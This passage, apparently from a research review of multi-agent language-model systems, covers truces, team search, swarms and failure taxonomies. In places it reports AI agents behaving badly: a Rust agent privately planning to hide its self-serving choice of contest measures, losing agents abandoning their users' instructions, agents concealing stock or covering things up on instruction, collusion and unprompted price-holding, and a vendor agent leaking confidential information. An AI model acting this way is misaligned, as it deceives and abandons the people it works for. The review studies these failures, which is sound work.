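The 98 percent figure reflects only how the runs ended. Mythos-class models often overpowered the other agents before making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative, and they can also do damage faster.

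In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents went beyond a truce and agreed to build the program in all three languages and keep whichever version performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, proposed the contest because it expected to win. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself not to appear to choose measures that favored it. Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript handed over the program and abandoned their own users' instructions.

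#### Is this a collective goal?

The contest is the strongest candidate so far, because the losers abandoned their assigned tasks to follow a group decision, which almost no agents in the earlier experiments had done. Nobody had told them to hold a contest or accept its result. An agent that cared only about its instructions might agree to a contest, since a fair chance of winning is better than an endless fight, but it would have no reason to honor the result after losing.

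An agent that tends to keep its promises would honor a truce, and so might one that dislikes conflict. Three copies of Mythos 5 would share any such tendency from Anthropic's training, so each would be proposing peace to two agents already disposed to accept it. That may help explain why truces were so common with this model, and it makes the result look more like a shared habit than a group goal. Putting one Mythos 5 agent with two agents from an older, more combative model would show whether the truce depends on which model the other agents use.

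It is also unclear what the group's goal would have been. The Rust agent tried to make Rust win throughout and used the contest to do it. The other two pushed for their own languages and then withdrew. Opponents in a lawsuit can agree to accept a judge's ruling without coming to want the same thing. If all three agents had shared the aim of having one working program, we would expect the two losers to have helped finish the Rust version, which Anthropic does not report.

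The agreement lasted for the rest of a four-hour run, with no change of members. If an experimenter replaced the two losers with fresh copies that had the original orders and could read the record of the contest, those copies would have to decide whether the result bound them. Human institutions depend on newcomers accepting decisions they had no part in. A single truce resembles a joint project that ended with the run. It also left two of the three users without the program they had requested, and nobody had asked them whether they would accept the contest.

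## Teams that search in parallel and share what they find

Agents that edit one program can break one another's work, but when agents search for the same thing, such as a denser packing of shapes or the rules of an unfamiliar game, one agent's failure does little harm to the others and a single success is enough. A fair test therefore compares the team with best-of-k, the best result from the same number of separate searches. Teams have beaten that baseline in several recent experiments, which are the strongest evidence that groups can exceed their members.

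### Identical agents with a shared log

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of two to five agents with the same number of agents working separately. "Test time" is the period after training, when people use the finished model. (Jongho Park, who led the study, is not the Park who led the Smallville project.)

All the agents in a team are copies of one model. They start at the same moment on one computer, with the same task and instructions, and nobody gives them roles or a leader. Each has its own memory and a private folder. They communicate through shared files, including a log that agents can add to but not erase and a record of scores. The instructions set out a routine:

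1. Claim a numbered slot and write down an approach that differs from those the other agents have claimed.
2. Measure every attempt with the task's own scoring and record the result.
3. Post findings with evidence, including failures.
4. Take over another agent's approach only if its measured result is clearly better, and even then keep one real difference.

The last rule is there to stop the agents from all crowding into one approach.

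### Games without instructions

Park and colleagues first used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid-based video games whose rules, goals and controls a player has to work out by playing. Each game has six to ten levels, and an agent may use up to five times as many actions per level as a person needed. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a team solved a game if any member cleared every level. The researchers ran 64 lone agents on each of the 25 public games, and 20 teams of each size.

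They calculated best-of-k from the lone runs. If s of n lone runs succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k runs contains at least one success is

best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. On a game called FT09, 6 of the 64 lone runs succeeded. There are 41,664 ways to choose three runs from 64, and 30,856 of them contain only failures. The best of three separate agents therefore succeeds 1 − 30,856 / 41,664 of the time, or 25.9 percent. Communicating teams of three solved FT09 in 90 percent of their runs.

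Averaged over all 25 games, teams of three solved 4.6 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for the best of three separate agents. Teams of five solved 8.0 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for the best of five separate agents. Nearly all the games were too hard for this model in any arrangement, and teams of five solved only four.

| Game | Lone runs that solved it | Best of five separate agents | Team of five |
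|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 of 64 | 39.9% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0 of 64 | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 1 of 64 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1 of 64 | 7.8% | 15% |
| The other 21 games | 0 | 0% | 0% |

LP85 is the most striking case. A lone agent may still be able to solve it despite the 64 failures, since an agent with a 4.6 percent success rate would fail 64 times in a row about one time in twenty. But even at that rate, at least one of five separate agents would succeed only about 21 percent of the time.

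Park and colleagues calculate that matching a team of three would take 13 separate agents and matching a team of five would take 33, and they suggest that communication becomes more valuable as teams grow. The figure of 33 is fragile. No lone run solved LP85, so a larger pool of separate agents can catch up only by doing better on the other games, and the estimates for two of those, AR25 and SB26, are each based on a single success. One more success on each would have cut the figure to 21. Two games, FT09 and LP85, also account for 87 percent of the five-agent teams' lead.

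Some results suggest a broader benefit, though. Teams of five got further than the best of five separate agents on 18 games and fell short on seven, by at most 0.85 of a level. On the benchmark's official score, which rewards agents for clearing levels in few actions, a lone agent averaged 3.8 percent. The average member of a five-agent team scored 8.9 percent, about the same as the best of five separate agents.

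#### What the teams spent

Teams of three wrote about 8 million tokens and teams of five about 24 million, nearly twice as many as the same number of agents working separately. Matching the teams with separate agents would have taken 3.8 times as many tokens as the team used for three agents and 4.9 times as many for five. These figures exclude tokens the agents read, including their teammates' notes, so the real saving is probably smaller.

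Separate agents solved more than communicating agents until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. Park and colleagues also gave a single agent the whole team's allowance of actions on LP85 and SB26. It peaked at 10 percent on LP85 and never finished SB26, so giving one agent more actions did not replace the team. But when five agents split one agent's allowance, they did worse than a single agent with the same total. This fits the finding of Kim and colleagues that members of larger teams may have too little budget left to reason well.

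Two features of the setup helped the teams but not the separate agents. A program paused any team member that got ahead of the slowest one, which gave the agents time to exchange what they had learned. The team's instructions also included advice that had little to do with teamwork, such as to keep working until time ran out and to switch to a different kind of approach after three attempts without improvement. Park and colleagues describe adding these instructions for teams. If the separate agents had no similar advice, part of the gap between them and the teams comes from a better prompt. Testing separate agents with the same advice would show how much.

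The benchmark is also not hard for newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Park and colleagues chose an older model partly because it left room for improvement. Their results don't show whether teams of newer models would gain as much on problems that are hard for those models.

### Packing shapes and shrinking a program

Park and colleagues then gave teams two problems that resemble research. In polyomino packing, agents write a program that fits up to 10,000 pieces, shaped like those in *Tetris*, into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces fill, averaged over 70 hidden test cases. Four communicating Claude Opus 4.6 agents had set the previous record of 0.894 in another study.

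| Model and time limit | Best lone agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 0.883 (60 runs) | 0.945 (20 teams of three) |
| Opus 4.6, 72 hours | 0.893 (12 runs) | 0.922 (2 teams of four) |
| Sonnet 4.6, 72 hours | 0.891 (12 runs) | 0.910 (2 teams of four) |

The paper's summary table lists 0.945 next to 0.893, which comes from a different model with a different time limit. The proper comparison is with 0.883, so the gap is slightly larger than it appears in the table.

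Teams did better in three hours than in 72, probably because, as the researchers say, each model had 20 three-hour team runs and only two 72-hour ones. All the scores in the table are the best of several runs. That suits a search for new records, where one success is enough, but it doesn't show how well a typical team did. The comparison was fair in computing time, since both sides had 180 agent-hours in the three-hour test and the lone agents had more than the teams in the longer tests.

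The logs of the record run show agents building on one another's work. The early methods placed each piece as low as possible and stalled near 0.80 because they left gaps that later pieces couldn't fill. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its version was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first one's message without reading its code, made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece, and passed 0.90. A third agent then also counted contact with the walls of the box. Other teams considered the same search but struggled to fit it into the two seconds allowed per test case. The strongest lone agent also tried the contact idea but did not get as far.

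The other problem was to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4 percent accuracy. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol for 96 hours. One team of four reached 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best human solution the researchers knew of. The researchers had made the human solution themselves by compressing a published model, so it did not come from a contest to write the smallest program.

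The team trailed for the first hour. Then one agent found a compact design, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes and worked on different parts of it. Near the end, one agent's version was 1,993 bytes, behind the team's best of 1,970. The agent combined its version with a teammate's smaller final layer and got to 1,959. This result is strong synergy in the stricter sense, but it comes from a single team run, and another run could give a different margin.

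### Why a score of progress matters

Park and colleagues explain the gains with a simple model. Suppose a task needs several improvements in a row, and two agents search for each. Agent A would need 1, 6 and 2 hours for the three steps, and agent B would need 5, 1 and 4. Working separately, A finishes first, after 9 hours. If they share every improvement as soon as one of them finds it, they need 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours. In general, if Xᵢⱼ is the time that agent i needs for step j,

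separate agents: T = minimum over i of (X₁ + X₂ + … for agent i)

sharing agents: T = (minimum over i of X₁) + (minimum over i of X₂) + …

The second total can never be larger than the first, because a team needs only one quick member at each step, while separate agents need one member that is quick at every step.

The advantage of sharing grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, each takes one agent an hour on average, and the chance of finding the next improvement is the same at every moment. Five agents that share will finish in two hours on average, while the fastest of five separate agents will need about 6.6 hours. With only one step, both groups take the same time on average.

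The model assumes that agents can tell at once when a step is complete and that passing it on takes no time or effort. The games, the packing task and the digit task nearly meet the first condition because each has a score that agents can check as often as they like. Without such a score, an agent may abandon its own solution for a teammate's worse one, much as teams in the tests by Pappu and colleagues diluted their experts' knowledge. The model also assumes that the agents keep searching in different ways, since five agents that all do the same thing after every exchange search no faster than one.

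This helps to explain why these teams did well on sequential work, while the teams that Kim and colleagues tested on Minecraft crafting did badly. Kim and colleagues' teams divided up a short job, whereas Park and colleagues' agents each attempted the whole task and shared the steps they finished.

#### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, and its official grader runs only after the agents finish. Agents can run their own checks, but these are often incomplete. In a task to set up a mailing list, the check that agents can see tests whether people can subscribe but not whether announcements reach them.

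A single Sonnet 4.6 agent solved 52.5 percent of the tasks, a communicating pair 60.7 percent, and two separate agents 62.4 percent if a task counts as solved when either agent succeeds. The communicating pair therefore did no better than the separate agents. The difference is less than two tasks, and Park and colleagues ran only two trials of each, so it doesn't show that communication did harm either.

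A user also couldn't reach this baseline in practice, because it relies on the official grader to pick the successful attempt. A user with two finished jobs and no grader would have to guess between them, and would succeed about 52.5 percent of the time. The pair did 8 points better than that. A single agent with twice the time might have done equally well, but the study did not include one.

### Forty-five agents looking for vulnerabilities

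A search for security flaws is structured differently, because there are many flaws to find and one discovery rarely depends on another. In the August 2026 report that also describes the swarms of game builders, Anthropic told 45 agents, all with the same instruction, to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own computer, and they shared a forum. They reviewed one another's work, and a separate agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. Anthropic compared this swarm with its usual method, in which separate agents each search an assigned part of the code.

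With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm therefore used about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability, a third as many as the separate agents. But Anthropic had confined the separate agents to the core code, and about half of the swarm's discoveries were outside it. Within the core code, the two used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. With a weaker model, Opus 4.8, the swarm found 41 vulnerabilities.

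The most plausible explanation is that the swarm did well largely because it could choose where to look. Anthropic did not test 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum, so the experiment can't separate the effect of communication from that of a wider search. The swarm was also still finding new vulnerabilities at a steady rate when it stopped, while the separate agents had a fixed set of places to search.

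The swarm found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate agents found. This suggests that assigning agents places to search still has some value, since a swarm that searches wherever discoveries seem easiest may miss the harder ones.

The agents in the swarm built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of vulnerability. Nobody assigned these specialties, so the division of labor was more spontaneous than that of the coding pairs that split files, though Anthropic still set the goal. Anthropic expects specialized swarms to outperform uncoordinated search in the future, but its comparison within the core code doesn't yet show that.

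### Ten thousand agents

The largest documented result is in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a flow can break down this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof also has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

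OpenAI divided agents running an unreleased model into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached the proof 88 hours after the first launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. While working on the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

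People steered this group more than Park and colleagues steered theirs. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. They also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

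There is also a dispute over credit. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumors about a result by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a version of the problem without viscosity. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models.

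The proof shows that a very large group of agents can solve a problem that people had not solved, but it doesn't show how much the group contributed. OpenAI gives no result for a single agent, for 100 agents on the same problem, or for 10,000 agents that could not communicate. The model was new and, according to the company, much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, so the model alone may explain some of the success.

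### Speed or ability?

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, may arrive as societies of agents that can do more than any one model. They compare this to earlier transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture, that were also social. The analogy makes the idea plausible but gives little evidence of how much each extra agent would add.

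The technologist Ramez Naam takes the opposite view in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), arguing that more agents mainly add speed. They solve many problems faster, but their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Naam finds that the measured gains are far smaller than those assumed in forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves at an ever faster rate. At a billion agents the gap is several orders of magnitude, though this estimate extrapolates from much smaller experiments. Naam accepts that data are scarce and that the estimates may need to change.

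The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay, mentions the Navier–Stokes proof in his introduction as one reason swarms have been in the news. The proof doesn't refute Naam, because 10,000 agents might have done in four days what one agent would have done in years, and that would be a gain in speed.

The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to put a number on the loss. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent therefore wrote half as many, and since they ran in parallel, the swarm could finish in half the time. In general, n agents are worth one agent with

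n^λ

times the tokens, where λ is less than 1 because agents partly duplicate one another's work. Ord estimates that ten times as many agents have the effect of three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

If that rule held for 10,000 agents, together they would match one agent with 81 to 625 times as many tokens as each of them has. Eighty-eight hours of their work would equal between ten months and six years of one agent's. Nobody has tested the rule at close to that size. Clark reports that Ord had hoped for a lower λ, because the estimated value is high enough for swarms to make an intelligence explosion more likely.

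Ord's rule assumes that a single agent could match a team's result given enough time. Park and colleagues' results cast doubt on this for some problems. Lone Sonnet 4.6 agents that packed shapes for up to 72 hours never passed 0.891, while a team of three reached 0.945 in nine agent-hours. If lone agents get stuck, a team can improve the result as well as the speed.

Naam could reply that these teams have only three to five agents, and that a gain from the first few is weak evidence about what the next million would add. Park and colleagues note that returns may diminish beyond five agents. Researchers could test this disagreement by giving the same hard problem, with a reliable score, to teams of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of one model, and comparing each team with an equal number of separate agents and with a single agent given a very long time limit.

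## Failure taxonomies drawn from execution traces

Park and colleagues read their teams' logs to find out how agents built on one another's work. Other researchers have read the traces of failed teams and compiled a failure taxonomy, a list of recurring faults with definitions. Such a list can show how groups of agents break down, which a benchmark score rarely does, but not whether a group does worse than its members, because an agent working alone might have made the same mistakes.

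### How people and models label the traces

The best-known taxonomy is MAST, from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It covers seven frameworks for building teams of agents. Two of them, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. Another, AG2, solves mathematics problems through conversation between agents. The work had three steps:

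1. Six people read 150 traces without a ready-made list of faults. They described what went wrong in their own words and grouped similar descriptions, until new traces stopped producing new kinds of fault.
2. Annotators labeled the same traces separately, compared their labels, and rewrote the definitions where they disagreed.
3. A language model, given the definitions and some examples, labeled the full collection of 1,642 traces.

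Raw agreement between annotators is misleading because most faults are absent from most traces. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

p is the share of labels that match, and c is the share that would match by chance. Suppose two people each find a fault in 10 percent of traces. Random labels at that rate would match 82 percent of the time, so a match of 95 percent gives a kappa of only 0.72. Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88 between people and 0.77 between the labeling model and people. Both figures are high, but the people had helped write the definitions, so people new to the definitions might agree less.

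Failure labels assigned by models may be unreliable. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three additional models judged the outcomes of team runs and sometimes disagreed about the cause of a failure, even when given the same inputs and definitions. MAST's list of faults is therefore more reliable than its count of how often each occurs.

### The 14 faults in MAST

The shares below come from the paper's latest revision (October 2025). Earlier revisions give different shares, and some charts in this one also show different values.

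| Category | Fault | Share of labeled faults |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Ignoring the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Ignoring the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
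| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Checking and stopping (23.5%) | Checking wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

In one case of withheld information, a supervisor agent wanted another agent to log in to a phone app. The second agent did not pass on the user name format given in the documentation, and the supervisor didn't ask for it and gave up after several failed logins. In a case of incomplete checking, ChatDev produced a chess program whose reviewer had checked only that the code compiled, without running it or testing it against the rules of chess. When a user asked for a chess game that accepted standard move notation, the team built one that took pairs of coordinates instead.

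Only the first of these examples needs two agents, since a lone programmer could also misread the request or skip the tests. By their definitions, only three of the 14 faults clearly depend on having a team: ignoring the assigned role, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information. Together they make up about 4 percent of the labels. Failures to ask for clarification and restarted conversations often involve a second agent, and including them brings the total to about 13 percent. The most common fault under "misalignment between agents", reasoning one way and acting another, happens inside a single agent. A team may still make single-agent faults more frequent, for example by splitting the history so that one agent repeats a step another has finished.

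MAST also has no way to record a goal that the group sets for itself. A team that agreed on a new aim and dropped its assignment would count as having drifted from the task.

### Failure rates by framework

Cemri and colleagues report failure rates of 41 to 87 percent, depending on the framework. They tested the frameworks on different tasks, so the rates can't be used to rank them. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) recounts the successes in 1,048 of the MAST traces whose answers could be checked.

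| Framework | Tasks | Runs | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | General knowledge (MMLU) | 42 | 45% |
| MetaGPT | General knowledge (MMLU) | 21 | 62% |
| Magentic-One | Questions that need web pages and files (GAIA) | 165 | 68% |
| AG2 | Mathematics and general knowledge | 597 | 83% |
| HyperAgent | Software repair (SWE-bench) | 223 | 100% |

These rates can't be taken at face value either. AG2 failed 80 percent of its runs on GSM-Plus, a test of school mathematics, yet it solved about 84 percent of the GSM-Plus problems in Cemri and colleagues' own experiments. Either the two groups of researchers define success differently or the reused traces contain an unusual number of failures.

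### Better roles and workflows

Cemri and colleagues tried to fix two of the frameworks without changing the underlying model. In ChatDev, they first rewrote the roles so that only a senior agent could end a discussion, because the product officer had sometimes ended one without consulting the chief executive. They then changed the workflow to send work back for revision until the technology officer confirmed that the team had addressed every review. For AG2, they wrote a clearer prompt with a verification step, and separately tried a new team of a solver, a coder and a verifier.

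| Team and test | Original | Clearer roles or prompt | New workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, writing whole programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short functions (HumanEval) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, school mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, school mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

Since the model stayed the same, a team's organization must account for some of its failures. But the largest gain, on whole programs, was from eight to 13 solved out of 32, and ChatDev still failed at most of them after both repairs. For AG2 with GPT-4, the new workflow made no detectable difference. The experiment also did not test a single agent with an equally careful prompt, and such an agent might have improved as much.

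### Debates that keep a wrong answer

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied only debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, whereas MAST covers many kinds of work. They ran 7,300 tasks in subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming, with open models ranging from very small to medium-sized. From the 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round, they built a taxonomy with six broad categories. Language models did most of the sorting. As a check, three people described the faults in 200 failed debates without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4 percent of the faults they described fitted one of its detailed labels.

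Most individual mistakes occurred in the first round. In the second, after reading one another's answers, agents often agreed on a wrong one, and they rarely broke that agreement in later rounds. To see which faults matter, the researchers also used a model to label 500 successful debates, without giving it the outcomes.

| Fault | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 35% | 35% |
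| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Any failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that debates fail because agents don't correct mistakes, not because they make more of them. But this contrast is partly true by definition, because a group that keeps a wrong view of the question until the end will usually give a wrong answer.

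Another of their results suggests that discussion helped overall. Across all the debates, the majority was right 39 percent of the time before the agents read one another's answers and 56 percent of the time at the end. Discussion turned a wrong majority into a right one in 21 percent of debates and did the reverse in 4 percent. The largest gain by far was on medical questions, but on ethical judgments discussion lowered the majority's accuracy by 9 points. A lone agent with several rounds to reconsider might have gained as much, but these figures show that communication can be useful even when it fails in many ways.

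On the same questions, seven agents did not fail significantly less often than three, and explicit roles had no detectable effect. Letting agents look up evidence, which a single agent can also do, cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on questions that combine several facts.

### Agents that work for different people

The teams described so far in this section worked for a single user. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents with different principals (the people or organizations they act for), such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent ran in its own container with private documents and permissions, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios in areas such as law, sales, security and commerce, using 2026 models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and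 Grok 4.6. Through automatic tagging and human checks, they identified 20 types of fault in four categories: finding and using other agents, correctly tracking who holds what, verifying claims, and conduct.

Lead agents often failed to contact agents that had what they needed, even though every lead could see a directory of agents. Whether they made contact depended mainly on whether the assignment named the documents the other agents held. In an antitrust case, one lead reported that an expert report was "not provided" when an agent in the directory had it.

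No agent in any trace went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe this as "zero verification", which is slightly too strong, since agents did compare claims with information they already had. For example, one agent trying to buy eight tents noticed that the merchant's story of a shortage conflicted with a public shipping board, and asked about it. The merchant's agent, which was hiding a stock of 40 tents, insisted that only two were available. The buyer's agent accepted this and bought nothing.

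Some of the faults come from the researchers' instructions. Several scenarios gave an agent a private memo telling it to cover something up, and agents often followed the memo even after seeing evidence against it. When a prompt encouraged buyers to collude, some models did so in almost every market and others consistently refused. No model colluded without such a prompt. The buyers showed no sign of developing a shared aim on their own, unlike the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game, which kept prices high without being told to.

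The researchers built every scenario so that no agent could complete it alone, so a normal comparison with a single agent isn't possible. Yet in their published legal examples, lead agents that contacted nobody still scored between 0.74 and 0.91 out of 1. The scoring rewarded what the lead could write from its own files, so failing to cooperate barely lowered the score. In contract negotiations, where each side had to agree with the other, teams of four scored lower than teams of two across 180 runs. This suggests that adding agents lowers performance, although the researchers present the comparison only as a description.

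An overall score can also hide harm to one side. Two agents settling a dispute over a service failure filed matching agreements for $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure, and it scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating each agent against the interests of the party it represents.

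### Faults that engineers report

Academic traces come from benchmarks, where tools usually work. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, identified 1,196 separate failures in public bug reports and code changes on GitHub and compared them with 397 failures described in research papers. Their taxonomy has 65 types and records whether the agent, something outside it or both caused the failure.

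About half of the GitHub incidents had causes outside the agent. The most common type, at 26 percent, was a fault in an external tool or service, such as one that had changed or was unavailable. Another 15 percent came from agents misusing tools. Planning failures made up 8 percent of the cases from research papers but less than 1 percent of those from GitHub.

In a random sample of 50 GitHub incidents, 39 were judged to have no suitable MAST label. This count depends on judgment, since a separate mapping between the two taxonomies suggested 33, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 cases. Two people labeling the same incidents had a kappa of 0.65 to 0.71, after a pilot in which agreement was only 0.3 to 0.4.

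The gap in MAST doesn't mean that it misses most failures of teamwork. Many of the GitHub incidents involve a single agent, and MAST distinguishes faults between agents more finely than the newer taxonomy does. GitHub also overrepresents failures that programmers notice and can fix, such as crashes. A team that settles on a wrong answer may produce no error message and lead to no bug report.

### Errors in runs that succeed

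If successful teams make the same mistakes as failed ones, finding a mistake in a failed run doesn't explain the failure. Pitre and colleagues found at least one fault in 91.2 percent of their successful debates. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST's labels to newer models. It reports incorrect verification in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94 and 50 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. This fault distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other, but some runs that had it still succeeded.

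Huang and colleagues added 780 web-research traces to those from MAST and had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves. At least one such error appeared in 54.3 percent of successful runs and 75.2 percent of failed ones. Two people audited 73 of the marks and both accepted 64, but they found 21 errors that the model had missed.

The researchers then traced what happened to each of the 3,044 errors.

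| What happened to the error | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent that made it corrected it | 20.3% |
| The agent that made it found another route | 14.3% |
| A managing agent redirected the work | 9.8% |
| Another agent repaired it | 1.4% |
| Nobody repaired it and it carried forward | 17.6% |
| Trivial cases, such as a harmless retry | 36.6% |

Agents here dealt with their own errors about 25 times as often as a peer did, which gives little support to the common argument that members of a team will catch one another's mistakes. Some imbalance is natural, since an agent gets the first chance to notice its own error. Managers also contributed much more than peers. The figures would look different in a team with a dedicated reviewer, and they leave out mistakes that an agent avoided because of something a teammate had said.

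To check whether the errors mattered, Huang and colleagues restarted failed runs from the moment of an error, both with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and with the error left in place. In four of seven combinations of framework and test, the correction raised the share of failed runs that then succeeded by 23 to 46 percentage points over restarting alone. In the other three, it made no clear difference.

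Of AG2's failed runs on school mathematics, 42 percent succeeded when restarted with the error still there, which shows how much depends on chance. A person reading only the original trace might have blamed that error for the failure. The corrections may also have helped partly because a stronger model wrote them, since many of the teams ran on a smaller one.

### The missing single-agent run

Cemri and colleagues start from the observation that teams often gain little over single agents, but their taxonomy doesn't test it. None of the other taxonomies includes a single agent attempting the same tasks on the team's budget. Without that comparison, a researcher can't tell whether a team failed because its members worked together or because the task was too hard for the model.

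Suppose a team fails 60 of 100 tasks and an annotator finds a coordination fault in 50 of those failures. If a single agent with the same budget solves 45 of the 60, teamwork probably made the group perform much worse. If the single agent fails all 60 and ten more, the team did better than its members despite its faults. The annotator's counts would be the same in both cases, so measuring the loss from teamwork requires running a single agent as well, as the studies of benchmarks, customer service and paired programming did.

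Choosing mainly failed runs creates a similar problem. It shows which faults occur when teams fail but not how often the same faults are harmless, which is why the comparisons with successful runs are so useful. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (Pi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes sorting records into categories from explaining what caused them. The restart experiment is a step toward explaining causes because it tests the effect of changing one event. A fuller test would also give a lone agent the same history up to just before the fault and ask it to finish the job.

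### Whether better models cure the failures

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove the faults listed in MAST, because a badly designed organization can fail even when its members are capable. Their repairs with an unchanged model support the idea that design matters, but don't show what a better model would do.

*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, running the same multi-agent system on five models. The tasks resemble escape rooms, and every model faced the same 200 rooms. Agents have to choose the order of the puzzles, find clues, solve the puzzles and use tools.

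| Model | Rooms solved | Hardest rooms solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.5% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 30.0% |

With the team unchanged, the best model solved almost three times as many rooms as the worst, a larger effect than that of either ChatDev repair. But stronger models did not make fewer errors of every kind. DeepSeek-R1 never chose the wrong puzzle, yet it picked out the right clue only 46 percent of the time, while each of the other four models did so at least 97 percent of the time. Many of these errors are ordinary mistakes in calculation or tool use, so the table doesn't show how much better the stronger models were at working together.

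Anthropic's results are more directly relevant to coordination, since changing the model greatly improved how groups of Claude agents pooled scattered facts and merged work on shared files. MAST attributes faults in these tasks to agents working together.

However, the agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study ran on models far newer than any in MAST and still accepted other agents' claims without checking them. Instructions also matter with strong models, as the added rules for Opus 5 agents at the full clinic showed. The conjecture's literal claim, that better models alone will not remove the failures, has therefore held up, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the organization matters more than the model. Testing the stronger claim would require running MAST's original tasks on current models with the original teams, the repaired teams, and a lone agent on the same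 budget.

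## Groups observed outside the laboratory

The researchers who ran the earlier experiments chose the tasks, the members and the length of each run. Agents also meet in less controlled settings, including a public project that has run for more than a year, a social network, and several unplanned groups that formed in 2026. None of these has a proper control, so they provide little evidence on whether groups outperform their members. They are more relevant to collective goals, because one group lasted long enough for most of its members to be replaced, and some of the others were not designed as groups.

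### The AI Village

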